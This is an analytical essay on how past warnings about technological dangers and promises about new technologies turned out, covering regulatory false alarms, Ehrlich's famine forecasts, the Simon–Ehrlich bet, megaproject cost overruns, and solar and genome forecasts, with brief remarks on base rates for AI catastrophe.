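In 1977 the researcher Edward Lawless published a collection of public controversies over technology. Allan Mazur, of Syracuse University, reexamined 31 of them in his book *True Warnings and False Alarms* (2004), including those over fluoridated water, the pesticide DDT, nuclear weapons tests and the birth control pill. The 31 dated from 1948 to 1971, so scientists had had decades to settle them. According to a review of the book in *Resources* magazine, Mazur judged 18 of the warnings (58%) true and 13 false.

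The main strength of this count is that Lawless chose cases because they were controversial, whereas a list drawn up today would favour famous disasters and blunders. Scientists later changed their minds about many of the cases. Lawless's list still leaves out warnings that never became controversial, either because everyone accepted them at once or because nobody listened.

Mazur also looked for early signs that separated the true warnings from the false ones. The source of a warning was the clearest sign. Warnings that reached the press as ordinary research from a recognised scientific institution were true more than twice as often as those from government officials or citizen campaigners. Warnings were also more likely to be true if they appeared on their own than if the news was already full of health scares. Warnings that journalists or campaigners had hyped were as likely to be true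 as the rest.

These signs need testing on new cases, because Mazur found them in a small sample after learning which warnings were true. They would have counted against Rachel Carson, whose 1962 book *Silent Spring* warned about DDT. Carson was a writer with some scientific training who did not work as a researcher at an institution. Her book came out soon after a false warning about weedkiller on cranberries and a true one about the drug thalidomide.

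### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

In their 2013 chapter *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner asked how often governments impose rules against dangers that turn out not to exist. The chapter appeared in the second volume of *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, a pair of reports from the European Environment Agency (EEA), which advises the European Union. The precautionary principle holds that governments may act against a serious danger before scientists are certain of it. Critics say the principle leads to needless regulation. Hansen and Tickner collected 88 alleged examples of such regulation from critics' writings and from interviews, then checked each one against scientific reviews.

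They accepted a case as a false alarm only if it met two conditions. First, a government must have imposed a rule, such as a ban or a warning label, because it suspected a danger. Second, later evidence must have given at least "high confidence", meaning a probability of 67% or more, that the danger was not real. Most cases failed one condition or the other:

| Category | What it means | Example | Cases |
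|---|---|---|---|
| Real risk | There was a hazard, and people or nature were exposed to it | Acid rain | 28 |
| Unresolved | The evidence is uncertain or disputed | Mobile phones and cancer | 32 |
| Unregulated alarm | People raised an alarm, but no government acted on it | The measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine and autism | 11 |
| Risk defined too narrowly | Critics looked at one danger and ignored others | Nuclear power | 7 |
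| Risk trade-off | Reducing one danger could increase another | Nitrites in cured meat | 6 |
| False alarm | A government acted, and the danger was not real | Saccharin | 4 |

Three past warnings turned out to be false alarms. In 1977, the United States required a warning label for saccharin because the sweetener caused bladder cancer in rats. Scientists later concluded that the mechanism in rats does not seem to matter in humans. In 1968, US regulators withdrew permission to irradiate canned bacon after a review found harm in animals that had eaten irradiated food. Later reviews found such food safe for consumers. In 1971, the US Department of Agriculture decided on extra planting because it expected Southern corn leaf blight, a crop disease, to destroy much of the harvest. The blight returned but did far less damage than the year before, probably because of the weather.

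The fourth case, swine flu, shows that acting on a false alarm is not always a bad decision. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a flu virus resembling the one that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919, and one of them died. As far as experts knew, every new flu strain had led to a major epidemic. President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country, at a planned cost of $135 million. The epidemic never came, and officials suspended the programme after about 40 million people had received the vaccine, because of a possible link to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. The disease affected about one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million others.

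The previous two flu pandemics had cost the United States $7 billion and $3.9 billion. If vaccination could have prevented a loss of that size, spending $135 million on it was worthwhile as long as the chance of a pandemic was above roughly 2% to 3.5%. This rough calculation leaves out the vaccine's side effects and the lawsuits, which probably cost the government another $100 million. It also doesn't show that immediate vaccination was better than making the vaccine and storing it until the virus spread, as one adviser had suggested. The programme's scientists also knew of a British test in which only four of six volunteers developed symptoms, all of them minor.

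Hansen and Tickner argue that false alarms often do less lasting damage than missed warnings, because governments can soon correct a false alarm. That is true of the swine flu alarm, but American regulators approved no new uses of food irradiation until the 1980s, and saccharin carried a warning label for more than twenty years.

### Disputes about the categories

Cox (2007) criticised the first version of the study, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*. Cox argued that the researchers called many highly uncertain risks "real" when nobody had demonstrated any harm. According to Cox, they treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values, for example, and statistical associations as proven causes. By those criteria even a nonexistent risk can count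 as real, which may be why the researchers found so few false alarms.

In the 2013 chapter, Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort some cases differently. They say they made their criteria and categories as open as possible so that others could repeat the work, and that having 88 cases makes them confident in the overall result. They also defend requiring strong evidence of safety, arguing that a lack of evidence of harm may only mean that nobody has looked for long enough. They note that the International Agency for Research on Cancer is so strict that it has listed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans.

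That example also supports the critics' case. If only one substance has ever met the agency's standard, a cancer scare could almost never count as a false alarm under a standard that strict, however weak the original evidence was. Because the standards differ, the cranberry scare counts as false in Mazur's study but as unresolved in Hansen and Tickner's.

The categories also don't distinguish dangers that were real but exaggerated. Hansen and Tickner class acid rain as a real risk because it harmed some highly sensitive forests, especially spruce and fir at high altitudes in the eastern United States. The government assessment they rely on also found that most forest ecosystems were not known to be suffering at the time. Under a yes-or-no verdict, someone who had predicted the death of forests everywhere would get the same credit as someone who had predicted damage to mountain spruce, even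 though overestimating how bad an outcome will be is a form of catastrophizing.

### Whether false alarms are rare

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed warnings, which are real harms that people ignored or denied. To check this, researchers would have to sort a fair sample of warnings into four groups:

| | The government acted | The government did not act |
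|---|---|---|
| The danger was real | Successful precaution | Missed warning |
| The danger was not real | Regulatory false alarm | Harmless or ignored scare |

*Late Lessons* cannot show whether missed warnings are more common than false alarms, because its editors chose case studies to show what happens when warnings go unheeded. Hansen and Tickner searched for regulatory false alarms and found four, but most of the other chapters are histories of missed warnings, such as those about asbestos and leaded petrol. In the European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?*, David Gee counts only five of the 34 case studies as examples of precautionary action. When the editors of the first volume asked industry representatives for examples of unnecessary precaution, they received none that they considered suitable, which is mild evidence for Hansen and Tickner's view.

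Mistaken regulations may also be rare because regulators are reluctant to act, rather than because warnings are accurate. Suppose campaigners raise 100 alarms, half of them false, and a regulator acts on 30 of the true alarms and two of the false ones. Only about 6% of the resulting regulations are mistaken, compared with 50% of the alarms. Hansen and Tickner themselves suggest that regulators are more likely to miss real dangers because they concentrate on avoiding false alarms.

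Their headline result, four out of 88, is about 5%. But the 88 cases include many that are neither true warnings nor errors by their definition, and the share of false alarms rises when the calculation leaves those out or treats them differently:

| Cases counted | False | Real | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the "false alarm" and "real risk" categories | 4 | 28 | 13% |
| The same, with all 11 unregulated alarms counted as false | 15 | 28 | 35% |
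| The same, with the 32 unresolved cases split evenly | 31 | 44 | 41% |
| Mazur's 31 controversies | 13 | 18 | 42% |

The second row understates how often the alarms were right, because some unregulated dangers were real, such as the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women. The even split in the third row is an assumption, so its closeness to Mazur's figure is a coincidence. The sample is also unusual because critics nominated every case as a false alarm. A list of all warnings would also include true ones that no critic disputed and false ones that everybody has forgotten. The table shows that a reader can get almost any answer from 5% to 41% from the same 88 cases.

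Missed warnings may do more harm than false alarms, even if false alarms are common. Senior public health scientists warned about leaded petrol in 1925, but the industry kept a near monopoly on research into it until the 1970s, and industry campaigns to create doubt delayed action on several other products. Gee estimates that late action on known hazards has caused millions of deaths worldwide. The four regulatory false alarms did far less harm, although the EEA's editors had picked some of the worst missed warnings for comparison.

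### Warnings that prevent the harm

People may also call a warning false in hindsight because others heeded it and prevented the harm. In the 1970s chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. Johnson & Johnson stopped using CFCs in its aerosols in 1977, eight years before scientists discovered the ozone hole. In 1987 governments agreed to cut CFC production. The worst of the predicted damage never happened, but scientists broadly agree that the danger was real.

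The warnings about the year 2000 computer fault are harder to judge. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so programmers warned that computers would mistake 2000 for 1900 and fail. Companies and governments spent huge sums on repairs, and the new year brought only minor problems. Some people concluded that the repairs had worked, and others that the danger had never been serious.

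The quiet new year is only weak evidence about whether the danger was real, because it was likely both if good repairs had averted a real danger and if there was never any danger. For example, if the chance of a quiet new year were 95% in the first case and 99% in the second, the outcome would favour "no danger" by only 99 to 95.

Systems that nobody repaired would be much better evidence. Suppose each had a 30% chance of failing if the danger was real and a 1% chance if it was not. If 20 of them all kept working, that would favour "no danger" by about a thousand to one, provided that they would have failed independently. Other evidence can also separate a successful warning from a false one:

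| Evidence | CFCs | Year 2000 fault |
|---|---|---|
| A test of the cause that does not depend on the outcome | Laboratory experiments showed that chlorine destroys ozone | Programmers set clocks forward and saw programs fail |
| Harm before the remedy took effect | The ozone hole appeared while CFC levels were still rising | Some programs failed early when they handled dates after 1999 |
| A comparison with those who did not act | Impossible, because everyone shares one atmosphere | Some countries did much less and had few serious problems |
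| Improvement after the remedy | CFC levels fell and the ozone layer began to recover | Impossible, because the date came only once |

The evidence strongly supports the warning about CFCs. The year 2000 computer fault was also real, but the experience of countries that did less to fix it suggests the most dramatic predictions exaggerated its effects. The comparison is imperfect because those countries often relied less on computers and used software that suppliers had already repaired for customers elsewhere.

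People who say that a warning prevented a disaster need evidence that the cause was real, that people acted in time, and that their action prevented the harm, not just that the disaster didn't happen.

### Forecasts of famine

Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford University biologist, made one of the best-known failed warnings. In a 1967 magazine article, he predicted vast famines between 1970 and 1985 in which "Hundreds of millions of people are going to starve to death" (quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Paul Ehrlich 1932-2026*, 2026). *The Population Bomb* (1968), which he wrote with Anne Ehrlich, opened with a similar forecast for the 1970s.

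Famines did occur in the 1970s, in countries such as Bangladesh and Cambodia, but they killed far fewer people than Ehrlich had forecast. The Genetic Literacy Project's *The battle to feed humanity is over* (2026), an opinion article, cites Our World in Data figures for famines that each killed more than 100,000 people. Deaths in these famines fell from 29.7 million in the 1960s to 1.1 million in the 2010s, while the world's population more than doubled. This comparison makes the improvement since Ehrlich's forecast look larger than it was, because most of the 1960s deaths came from a famine in China that ended before he wrote.

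According to the campaign group Population Connection, Ehrlich's defence was that his warnings were meant to prevent the famines, and that nobody could have foreseen how much the Green Revolution would raise crop yields. The first argument fits poorly with what happened. Ehrlich had called for smaller families and lower consumption, but much of the improvement in food supplies came from new crop varieties, fertiliser and irrigation, and that work had begun before his book appeared. As for the second, if the rise in yields was unforeseeable, Ehrlich had no good grounds for being so sure of famine.

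In 2009 Ehrlich still defended his book, saying that perhaps its most serious flaw was that it was "much too optimistic", according to the Washington Examiner's *Paul Ehrlich is dead. Regrettably, his legacy isn’t*. Tetlock's hedgehogs, the experts who explained most things with one big idea, defended their failed forecasts in much the same way.

This false alarm did more than economic harm. Dorling (2026), in *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary*, argues that Ehrlich's overemphasis on population growth influenced oppressive policies in some parts of the world. Demsas (2026), in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, criticises a tribute in a scientific journal for leaving out Ehrlich's support for coercive sterilisation in India. People who expect a catastrophe may accept measures they would otherwise find intolerable, and those measures can do great harm even if the catastrophe never comes.

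*In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026) describes an overpopulation forecast that extended a population curve even further. The scientists fitted past growth with a curve whose growth rate kept rising, so that the population became infinite on that date, but growth slowed instead.

### Scenarios of collapse

*The Limits to Growth* (1972) made a different kind of claim from Ehrlich's book, though the two are often grouped together. For the book, the environmental scientist Donella Meadows and colleagues used a computer model called World3 to simulate population, food, industry, pollution and natural resources. In *The Doom Franchise*, Recht (2026) describes the model as adding charts and numbers to Ehrlich's rough calculations, and compares both books with today's warnings about AI.

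Defenders of *The Limits to Growth* reply that it offered several scenarios, not a single forecast. The researchers ran their model with different assumptions about resources, technology and policy. In some runs population and industry collapsed during the 21st century, while in others people limited growth early enough for both to level off. In the standard run, which assumed no major change in behaviour, growth continued into the 21st century before it reversed, so the prosperity of the late 20th century does not refute the book.

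This is a fair defence against the charge that the forecast has already failed, but it also limits the credit the researchers can claim. If some scenarios end in collapse and others do not, almost any future will resemble one of them. A proper test would take the scenario whose assumptions came closest to what people did, then compare its later decades with events. Those decades are not over, so *The Limits to Growth* is unresolved, whereas Ehrlich's forecast of famine, which gave dates, was wrong.

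### The Simon and Ehrlich wager

In 1980 the economist Julian Simon, who believed that human ingenuity would overcome shortages, made a bet with Ehrlich about natural resources. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose $1,000 worth of chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. If the metals' price after inflation was higher in 1990, Simon would pay the difference, and if it was lower, Ehrlich would. All five prices fell, and Ehrlich owed Simon $576.07, as Meadows recounts. Ehrlich replied that Simon was like a man who jumps off the Empire State Building and says things are going well as he passes the tenth floor.

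Many people have cited Simon's win in his bet with Ehrlich as proof that fears of scarcity are mistaken, but the result depended on when the bet started. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill?*, recalculated the bet for all 99 ten-year periods between 1900 and 2008. Ehrlich would have won 61.6% of them, and the decade from 1980 was one of his 15 worst. An analysis quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Revisiting Simon-Ehrlich* (2010) found that Simon would have won eight of the ten bets starting in the 1980s, while Ehrlich would have won six of the ten starting in the 1990s.

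Pooley and Tupy (2020), in *The Simon–Ehrlich bet re-examined*, extended the data to 2019, left out war years, and found the opposite, that Simon would have won 69.9% of the time. There is a case for excluding war years, because wars can raise metal prices without any lasting scarcity, but doing so also seems to favour Simon. They also report that the metals' "time price", the amount of work needed to buy them, fell by 87.2%. That measure falls when wages rise, even if the metals become no cheaper.

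Both percentages are less precise than they look, because consecutive ten-year periods share nine years. Kiel and colleagues' 99 bets therefore contain only about ten separate decades, and winning six of ten is close to what a coin toss would produce. Longer periods do not settle the argument either. Econlib's *A Longer-Term Simon-Ehrlich Bet* describes Hannah Ritchie's finding that the five metals' prices in 2022 were not much different from those in 1900. In *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years*, Kirchner found that Simon would have led for the first 99 years of a bet made in 1900, but that only copper and nickel were cheaper in 2024 than at the start.

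Metal prices are also a poor measure of whether civilisation is heading for disaster. Kiel and colleagues point out that these prices respond to recessions, political upheaval, cartels and speculation as well as to scarcity. Simon's win in 1990 did not show that environmental dangers in general were exaggerated, and the famine forecast would still have been wrong if Ehrlich had won.

### From local hazards to global ones

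None of these records gives a useful base rate for warnings of an unprecedented global catastrophe. Most cases in the two systematic studies concerned a particular product or pollutant. Scientists could compare people who were exposed with people who were not, and governments could withdraw a product after the first injuries. A danger that threatens everyone at once may leave no unexposed group to study and no chance to correct a mistake.

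Hansen and Tickner's 88 cases include two dangers to the whole planet, ozone depletion and global warming, both of which they class as real. Two cases are too few for a base rate, especially when critics chose them. It would therefore be unjustified to put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 58% because Mazur found that 58% of warnings were true, or at zero because Ehrlich wrongly predicted famines.

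## How past promises about technology turned out

Large construction and computer projects provide the best record of promises about technology, because their planners write down what each project should cost and deliver before work begins. Overall, projects have done poorly against these plans, but the results vary greatly between technologies.

### Costs, schedules and benefits of large projects

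Bent Flyvbjerg, an economic geographer, has collected such records for more than two decades. In *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou (2026) compare actual with estimated costs for 11,011 projects of 23 types. They adjust for inflation and use the estimate made at the final decision to build. The table shows some of their results.

| Project type | Projects | Average cost as a multiple of the estimate | Share more than 50% over budget |
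|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 41 | 1.01 | 2% |
| Wind power | 84 | 1.12 | 7% |
| Roads | 2,086 | 1.15 | 10% |
| Rail | 372 | 1.39 | 27% |
| Information technology (IT) | 5,360 | 1.73 | 18% |
| Nuclear power | 196 | 2.20 | 55% |

The sample includes only 41 solar projects, but a separate Boston University study of 662 energy projects found a similar pattern. Hurley, writing for the university, reports that the average project in that study cost 40% more than planned and took almost two years longer. Nuclear plants overran their budgets by 102.5% on average, while solar projects often finished early or below cost. Flyvbjerg and colleagues argue that solar does better because a solar farm repeats one small standard unit many times, whereas builders design most nuclear plants individually and have less chance to learn from repetition.

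The average cost overrun for IT projects, 73%, is misleading because a minority of projects with very large overruns raise it. Budzier and Flyvbjerg (2013), in *Overspend?*, found that the typical public-sector IT project had no cost overrun, though it took 24% longer than expected. Of the 5,360 IT projects in the table, 18% went more than 50% over budget, and according to Percival, in *When IT Projects Go Wild*, those projects overran by 453% on average. The other 82% must therefore have cost about 12% less than planned. A government budgeting for a hundred IT projects needs a large correction for optimism, even though a manager estimating the cost of one ordinary project may need none.

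About half of the 11,011 projects stayed within budget. Only 8.5% of the projects in Flyvbjerg's data met both their budget and their schedule, and fewer than 1% also delivered the promised benefits, according to strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?*. In *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why*, Flyvbjerg (2014) had earlier estimated the success rate at one in a thousand by multiplying three chances of one in ten. This assumes the three are independent, but a well-run project is more likely to succeed on all of them.

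Forecasts of benefits were more accurate than forecasts of costs. *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (Flyvbjerg and Bester, 2021) reports benefits for 786 public projects, which on average delivered 94% of what planners had forecast. But 532 of these were roads, which did well, while rail projects delivered only 66%. Benefits were also usually measured by use in the first year, such as the number of passengers, which doesn't show whether a railway revived a region.

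Unexpected benefits sometimes make up for a project's cost overruns. Denmark's Great Belt bridge cost 45% more than planned, but its benefits were 90% higher than forecast. In about 80% of projects, however, extra benefits did not make up for the extra costs.

### Honest mistakes and deliberate understatement

In *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002) studied 258 transport projects and concluded that lying explained the low cost estimates better than error did. Flyvbjerg argued that honest mistakes would fall on both sides of the true cost, and that experts would learn from decades of overruns. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman replied that experts often fail to learn from other people's mistakes.

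In *Top-Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management*, Flyvbjerg (2021) says the two later agreed that both causes matter. Honest optimism is likely to be the main cause when the stakes are low, and deliberate understatement when a minister or chief executive badly wants a project. Some evidence for deliberate understatement comes from admissions. A consultant recalled an engineer explaining that "if we gave the true expected outcome costs nothing would be built". That remark is second-hand and anonymous, but the French architect Jean Nouvel has said publicly that politicians often announce a budget because it is acceptable, and reveal the real price later.

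Cost overruns can also occur without lying or optimism. Suppose ten roads will each cost 100 million euros. Honest but imprecise estimates put five of them at 80 million and five at 120 million, so the average estimate is exactly right. A government that can afford five roads chooses the five that look cheapest, and each one costs 25% more than estimated.

Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, proved that this happens whenever projects are chosen using uncertain estimates, and that stricter selection increases the disappointment. They also showed that the chosen projects are better on average than projects chosen at random, so an overrun does not make the forecasts useless. They accept that deliberate deception occurs, and Flyvbjerg and Bester accept that selection could produce overruns even if every estimate were honest.

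The size of the error also depends on which estimate a researcher starts from. In *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects*, Eliasson (2024) followed Swedish transport projects from their first appearance in the national plan. Estimates rose by 28% on average between early and late planning, but costs rose only about 7% between the go-ahead and completion. The government rarely cancelled a project once it was in the plan, which gives promoters a reason to start with a low figure. Eliasson works for the Swedish Transport Administration, which runs these projects, though other researchers have found the same pattern.

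The records show that promises about large projects are biased, but not how much of the bias comes from dishonesty. Selection probably affects promises about new technologies too. If a hundred inventors make honest guesses about what their inventions will do, those who guess too high are the most likely to attract money and headlines.

### Optimism about new weapons

Lin (2026), in *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, describes a series of American weapons that officials called revolutionary:

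- **Missile defence.** In 1966 the Secretary of the Army said that "All major engineering problems have been solved" for Nike-X, a system of nuclear-armed interceptors. The one site that opened, in 1975, closed within months.
- **The Strategic Defense Initiative.** President Reagan's plan to shield the whole country from Soviet missiles cost tens of billions of dollars and produced no deployed weapons.
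- **The airborne laser.** A former Air Force secretary suggested that this aircraft-mounted weapon might rank with the atomic bomb and the microchip. The government shelved it in 2011.
- **The rail gun.** The Navy spent about $500 million over fifteen years on a gun that fires projectiles by electromagnetic force, then cancelled it in 2021 because of problems such as rapid barrel wear.

Hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can manoeuvre, do work. But Ukraine has intercepted many of those Russia has fired, and the rest have done little more damage than ordinary ballistic missiles.

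A weapon can also work as promised and still have unforeseen harmful effects. In the early 1970s the United States began putting several warheads on one missile, each aimed at a separate target. It expected to keep this advantage for a generation, but the Soviet Union soon did the same with larger missiles that could carry more warheads. Each side could then destroy the other's land-based missiles with a fraction of its own, which gave both a reason to strike first in a crisis.

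Lin proposes three groups of causes. The psychological ones include the planning fallacy and motivated reasoning, which Lin thinks helped American officials believe the Soviet Union would be slow to match their multiple-warhead missiles. The cultural causes include the armed forces' "can-do" attitude and the widespread belief that radar and the atomic bomb won the Second World War. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger argued that strategic defence was so desirable that its builders would solve any problem. The organisational causes include competition for money between the services, and programme managers who know candour could end their programmes. Outsiders often can't tell whether a manager is lying or sincerely believes the optimistic account.

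These explanations are plausible, but Lin chose the cases to illustrate them and did not count how many weapons programmes delivered what was promised. Some clearly did, including those for precision-guided weapons and stealth aircraft, which helped the United States and its allies defeat Iraq's army quickly in 1991.

### The Long Boom

In July 1997 *Wired* magazine published "The Long Boom", in which Peter Schwartz and Peter Leyden imagined how technology and open markets would transform the world by 2020. The cover announced, "We're facing 25 years of prosperity, freedom and a better environment", as Dunn (2022), in *The end of the Long Boom*, recalls. Some of the article's promises were specific enough to check:

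| Promise | What happened |
|---|---|
| Growth that could eventually double the world economy every dozen years | World output roughly doubled once between 1997 and 2022 |
| A boom that would end the US budget deficit by about 2000 | The budget was in surplus from 1998 to 2001, then back in deficit |
| A solid Russian economy by about 2005, with little risk of a reversal | The economy was growing in 2005, but Russia later became more authoritarian and invaded Ukraine |
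| "Clean" fossil fuels | Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose |
| People on Mars by 2020 | Nobody has been there |

The article also predicted that science would cure cancer and end poverty and hunger. Extreme poverty has fallen greatly, especially in China, but none of the three has disappeared.

A sidebar listed ten "scenario spoilers" that could cut the boom short. The list often circulates online as an eerily accurate prophecy, and Snopes' *Did Wired Mag Publish ‘Scary Accurate’ Predictions About 21st Century in 1997?* confirms that it is genuine. Read strictly, it is much less accurate than its reputation:

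| Spoiler | Did it happen by 2022? |
|---|---|
| A new cold war between the US and China, close to a hot one | Partly: rivalry and a trade war |
| New technologies fail to raise productivity | Mostly no, though productivity growth slowed after the mid-2000s |
| Russia becomes a kleptocracy or a nationalist threat to Europe | Yes |
| European integration grinds to a halt | No: the EU expanded eastwards, though Britain left |
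| Climate change disrupts food supplies and causes famines | Partly: the climate warmed, with local damage to harvests |
| Crime and terrorism make the world retreat in fear | Partly: the attacks of September 11, 2001, but US crime fell |
| Pollution causes a surge in cancer that overwhelms health systems | No |
| Energy prices soar and alternatives to oil fail to appear | Partly: prices spiked, but alternatives spread |
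| A plague kills 200 million people or more | Partly: COVID-19 killed far fewer |
| A social backlash stops progress | Partly: voters turned against globalisation in several countries |

In *The Curse of the Long Boom*, Karpf says that basically all of the spoilers happened and treats this as a sign of how badly the forecast failed. Leyden also says that all ten appeared "in some form", but takes the boom's survival as evidence of its strength. Leyden argues, in a defence Karpf quotes, that the main story came true because the number of internet users grew from 25 million to 4 billion and China became a superpower. Both writers are lenient in judging whether a spoiler happened, because counting more of them supports either argument.

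Karpf mainly objects that Schwartz and Leyden started from optimism and then looked for trends to support it, and that people can't learn from failed predictions if they reinterpret them as successes. According to Kottke's *Revisiting the Long Boom*, the sidebar did call the boom "one possible future". But forecasters normally offer several scenarios to show a range of futures, as *The Limits to Growth* did. *Wired* offered only one, and its cover left out the word "possible".

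Leyden's internet figures were a success, but most of the clear failures concern politics and society. Leyden showed the same weakness in a 2022 essay. He wrote that American politics had left the Reagan–Trump era behind in 2020, but Donald Trump won the presidency again in 2024.

### The promises of the human genome

On 26 June 2000, President Bill Clinton announced the first draft of the human genome, the complete set of human genetic instructions. He said it would revolutionise the diagnosis, prevention and treatment of most diseases, and that our children's children might know cancer "only as a constellation of stars".

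The technical work of the Human Genome Project went better than planned. Its scientists declared the sequence finished in April 2003, two years early and under budget. They could not sequence the last 8% of the genome with the methods of the time, and that part was not finished until 2022.

The medical benefits came more slowly. In the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 2001, Francis Collins, who led the American public project, and the geneticist Victor McKusick predicted that by 2010 doctors would have genetic tests to predict up to a dozen common conditions. Companies were selling such tests by then, but many had little predictive value. In 2010 Nina Paynter and colleagues reported on about 19,000 women they had followed for about 12 years. A score based on 101 genetic variants did not improve predictions of heart disease based on ordinary risk factors, such as blood pressure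 and family history.

Collins and McKusick also expected that by 2020 gene-based drugs would be on the market for diabetes, high blood pressure and mental illness, and that doctors would match cancer treatment to the genetic profile of each tumour. The cancer forecast partly came true, because doctors now choose drugs this way for some cancers, including many lung cancers. Most patients with the other three diseases still took older kinds of drugs in 2020. Some benefits came for other diseases, such as new drugs for high cholesterol in 2015 and a gene-editing treatment for sickle cell disease in 2023. Nobody can say exactly how much later these would have come without the project.

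### Benefits that sceptics and officials underrated

Official forecasts of solar power were wrong in the opposite direction. In 2009, when the world had 23 gigawatts of solar capacity, the International Energy Agency, which advises governments, projected 244 gigawatts by 2030. The world passed that figure in 2016, as *The Economist* reported in 2024. Even Greenpeace, a campaign group that wanted solar power to succeed, had projected only 921 gigawatts by 2030. The total exceeded 1,400 gigawatts by the end of 2023.

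Forecasts of cost were just as one-sided. Rupert Way and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projection was 2.6% a year and every one was below 6%, but the actual fall was 15% a year. The projections came from models that shared many assumptions, so their errors were not independent.

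The IEA replies that its scenarios show where particular policies would lead and are not forecasts. This defence is reasonable for any one scenario, since governments did adopt stronger policies, but less convincing for a series of scenarios that the agency kept raising and that kept turning out too low.

Solar power is a famous case because of its success, so it can't show that official bodies usually underestimate new technology. In the early 1970s, the International Atomic Energy Agency overestimated the growth of nuclear power, expecting at least 3,600 gigawatts of capacity by 2000, about ten times what the world had that year.

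Individual sceptics have made similar mistakes. In 1995 the astronomer Clifford Stoll wrote in *Newsweek* that online shopping would fail and that no online database would replace the daily newspaper. Amazon opened its online bookshop that year. Quartz points out that Stoll was right about several problems, including unreliable information online, but wrongly concluded that they would stop the internet from succeeding. Stoll later called the article a "howler". Lin describes a 1977 government report that similarly doubted the satellite navigation system GPS, criticising the programme because its future users had not formally established a need for it.

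### Whether people overestimate the short run and underestimate the long run

Amara's Law, a popular saying named after the futurist Roy Amara, is that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. Lin accepts it and suggests this happens because early forecasters focus on obvious direct uses, many of which fail, and miss the indirect uses that appear later. Electricity, for instance, never became an important weapon, but it made radar and guided missiles possible.

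Lin supports the saying with examples, but counterexamples are easy to find. The solar projections were too low even a few years ahead, and the nuclear projections were far too high 25 years ahead. The scored studies of long-range forecasts don't settle whether the saying is true, because they mostly record whether and when something happened, not how large an effect people expected it to have.

The closest thing to a systematic test uses the "hype cycle", an annual chart by the consultancy Gartner that places technologies on a path from excitement through disappointment to widespread use. *The Economist* traced technologies over time in 2024 and estimated that perhaps a fifth completed that path. About six in ten of those that fell into disappointment never recovered. The test is only partial, because Gartner's placements are judgements and the charts do not measure long-run forecasts, but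 it suggests that early disappointment is not a sign of later success.

The saying probably seems truer than it is because people remember the technologies that recovered. Lin notes that we hear little today about innovations that proved not to be worth the trouble. The saying is also hard to refute, since the short run has no defined end. In 2010, when critics complained that the genome project had produced few treatments, Collins answered in *Nature* with a version of the saying. Some of the promised benefits followed, but a defender of the rail gun could make the same argument today.

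### How people remember failed promises

A promise without a date can't be shown to have failed, and Clinton's remark about cancer was dated so loosely that it can't be judged for decades. People may also keep believing a promise after its date has passed. In 1975 a *BusinessWeek* article suggested that computers would rid offices of paper within a decade. According to Quartz, people kept repeating the forecast through the 1980s and 1990s, though offices used more paper for much of the 1990s. Leyden now says that reaching Mars "might take another decade or so", and Open Culture's *How to Predict What the World Will Look Like in 2122* (2022) reports that Schwartz still believes in the long boom. By contrast, people still cite Ehrlich's prediction of famines, which had a deadline of 1985, as a failure.

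Failed warnings are more visible than failed promises mostly because of how the forecasts were worded. A warning of eventual collapse is as easy to postpone as a promise of eventual abundance, and the Navy's rail gun failed visibly because someone had to end its funding. But a missed promise usually leaves life much as it was, so few people notice, while a disaster that doesn't happen on the predicted date makes a good story. People also soon take fulfilled promises for granted, as they have with GPS.

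Remembered cases are therefore a poor basis for judging whether hopeful or fearful forecasters have done worse. It is much safer to use lists that people made before they knew the outcomes, such as Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations or the controversies Lawless collected.

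## How money and commitment shape forecasts in companies and campaign groups

The managers of American weapons programmes had budgets to protect, and Ehrlich had his reputation to protect after predicting famine. Many forecasts about new technologies come from people who also have money or a reputation at stake, because those who know a technology best often work for a company that sells it or a group that campaigns against it. Such a stake can affect forecasts in several ways that are easy to confuse.

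### Changed beliefs, guarded statements and selection

People may sincerely come to believe what it benefits them financially to believe. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of people the file of a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident, randomly assigned them to play the plaintiff or the defendant, and paid them a bonus for correctly predicting what a real judge would award. When people knew their roles before reading the file, the plaintiffs' predictions were on average about $18,600 higher than the defendants'. When they learned their roles only afterwards, the gap was about $6,900. Because the roles were random, people's choice of side cannot explain the gap.

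People may also say things they don't believe. A chief executive who privately expects a product to be late may still tell investors that it is on schedule.

Selection can also make a company's staff more optimistic than a campaign group's, even if everyone is honest and nobody changes their mind. Suppose that 50 of 100 engineers put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 2% and the other 50 put it at 20%. An AI company hires 40 of the less worried engineers and 10 of the more worried ones, so its staff's average estimate is 5.6%. A campaign group then hires only from the remaining worried engineers, so its average is 20%. This gap comes entirely from who joined each organization, though it could be mistaken for an effect of money and group loyalty.

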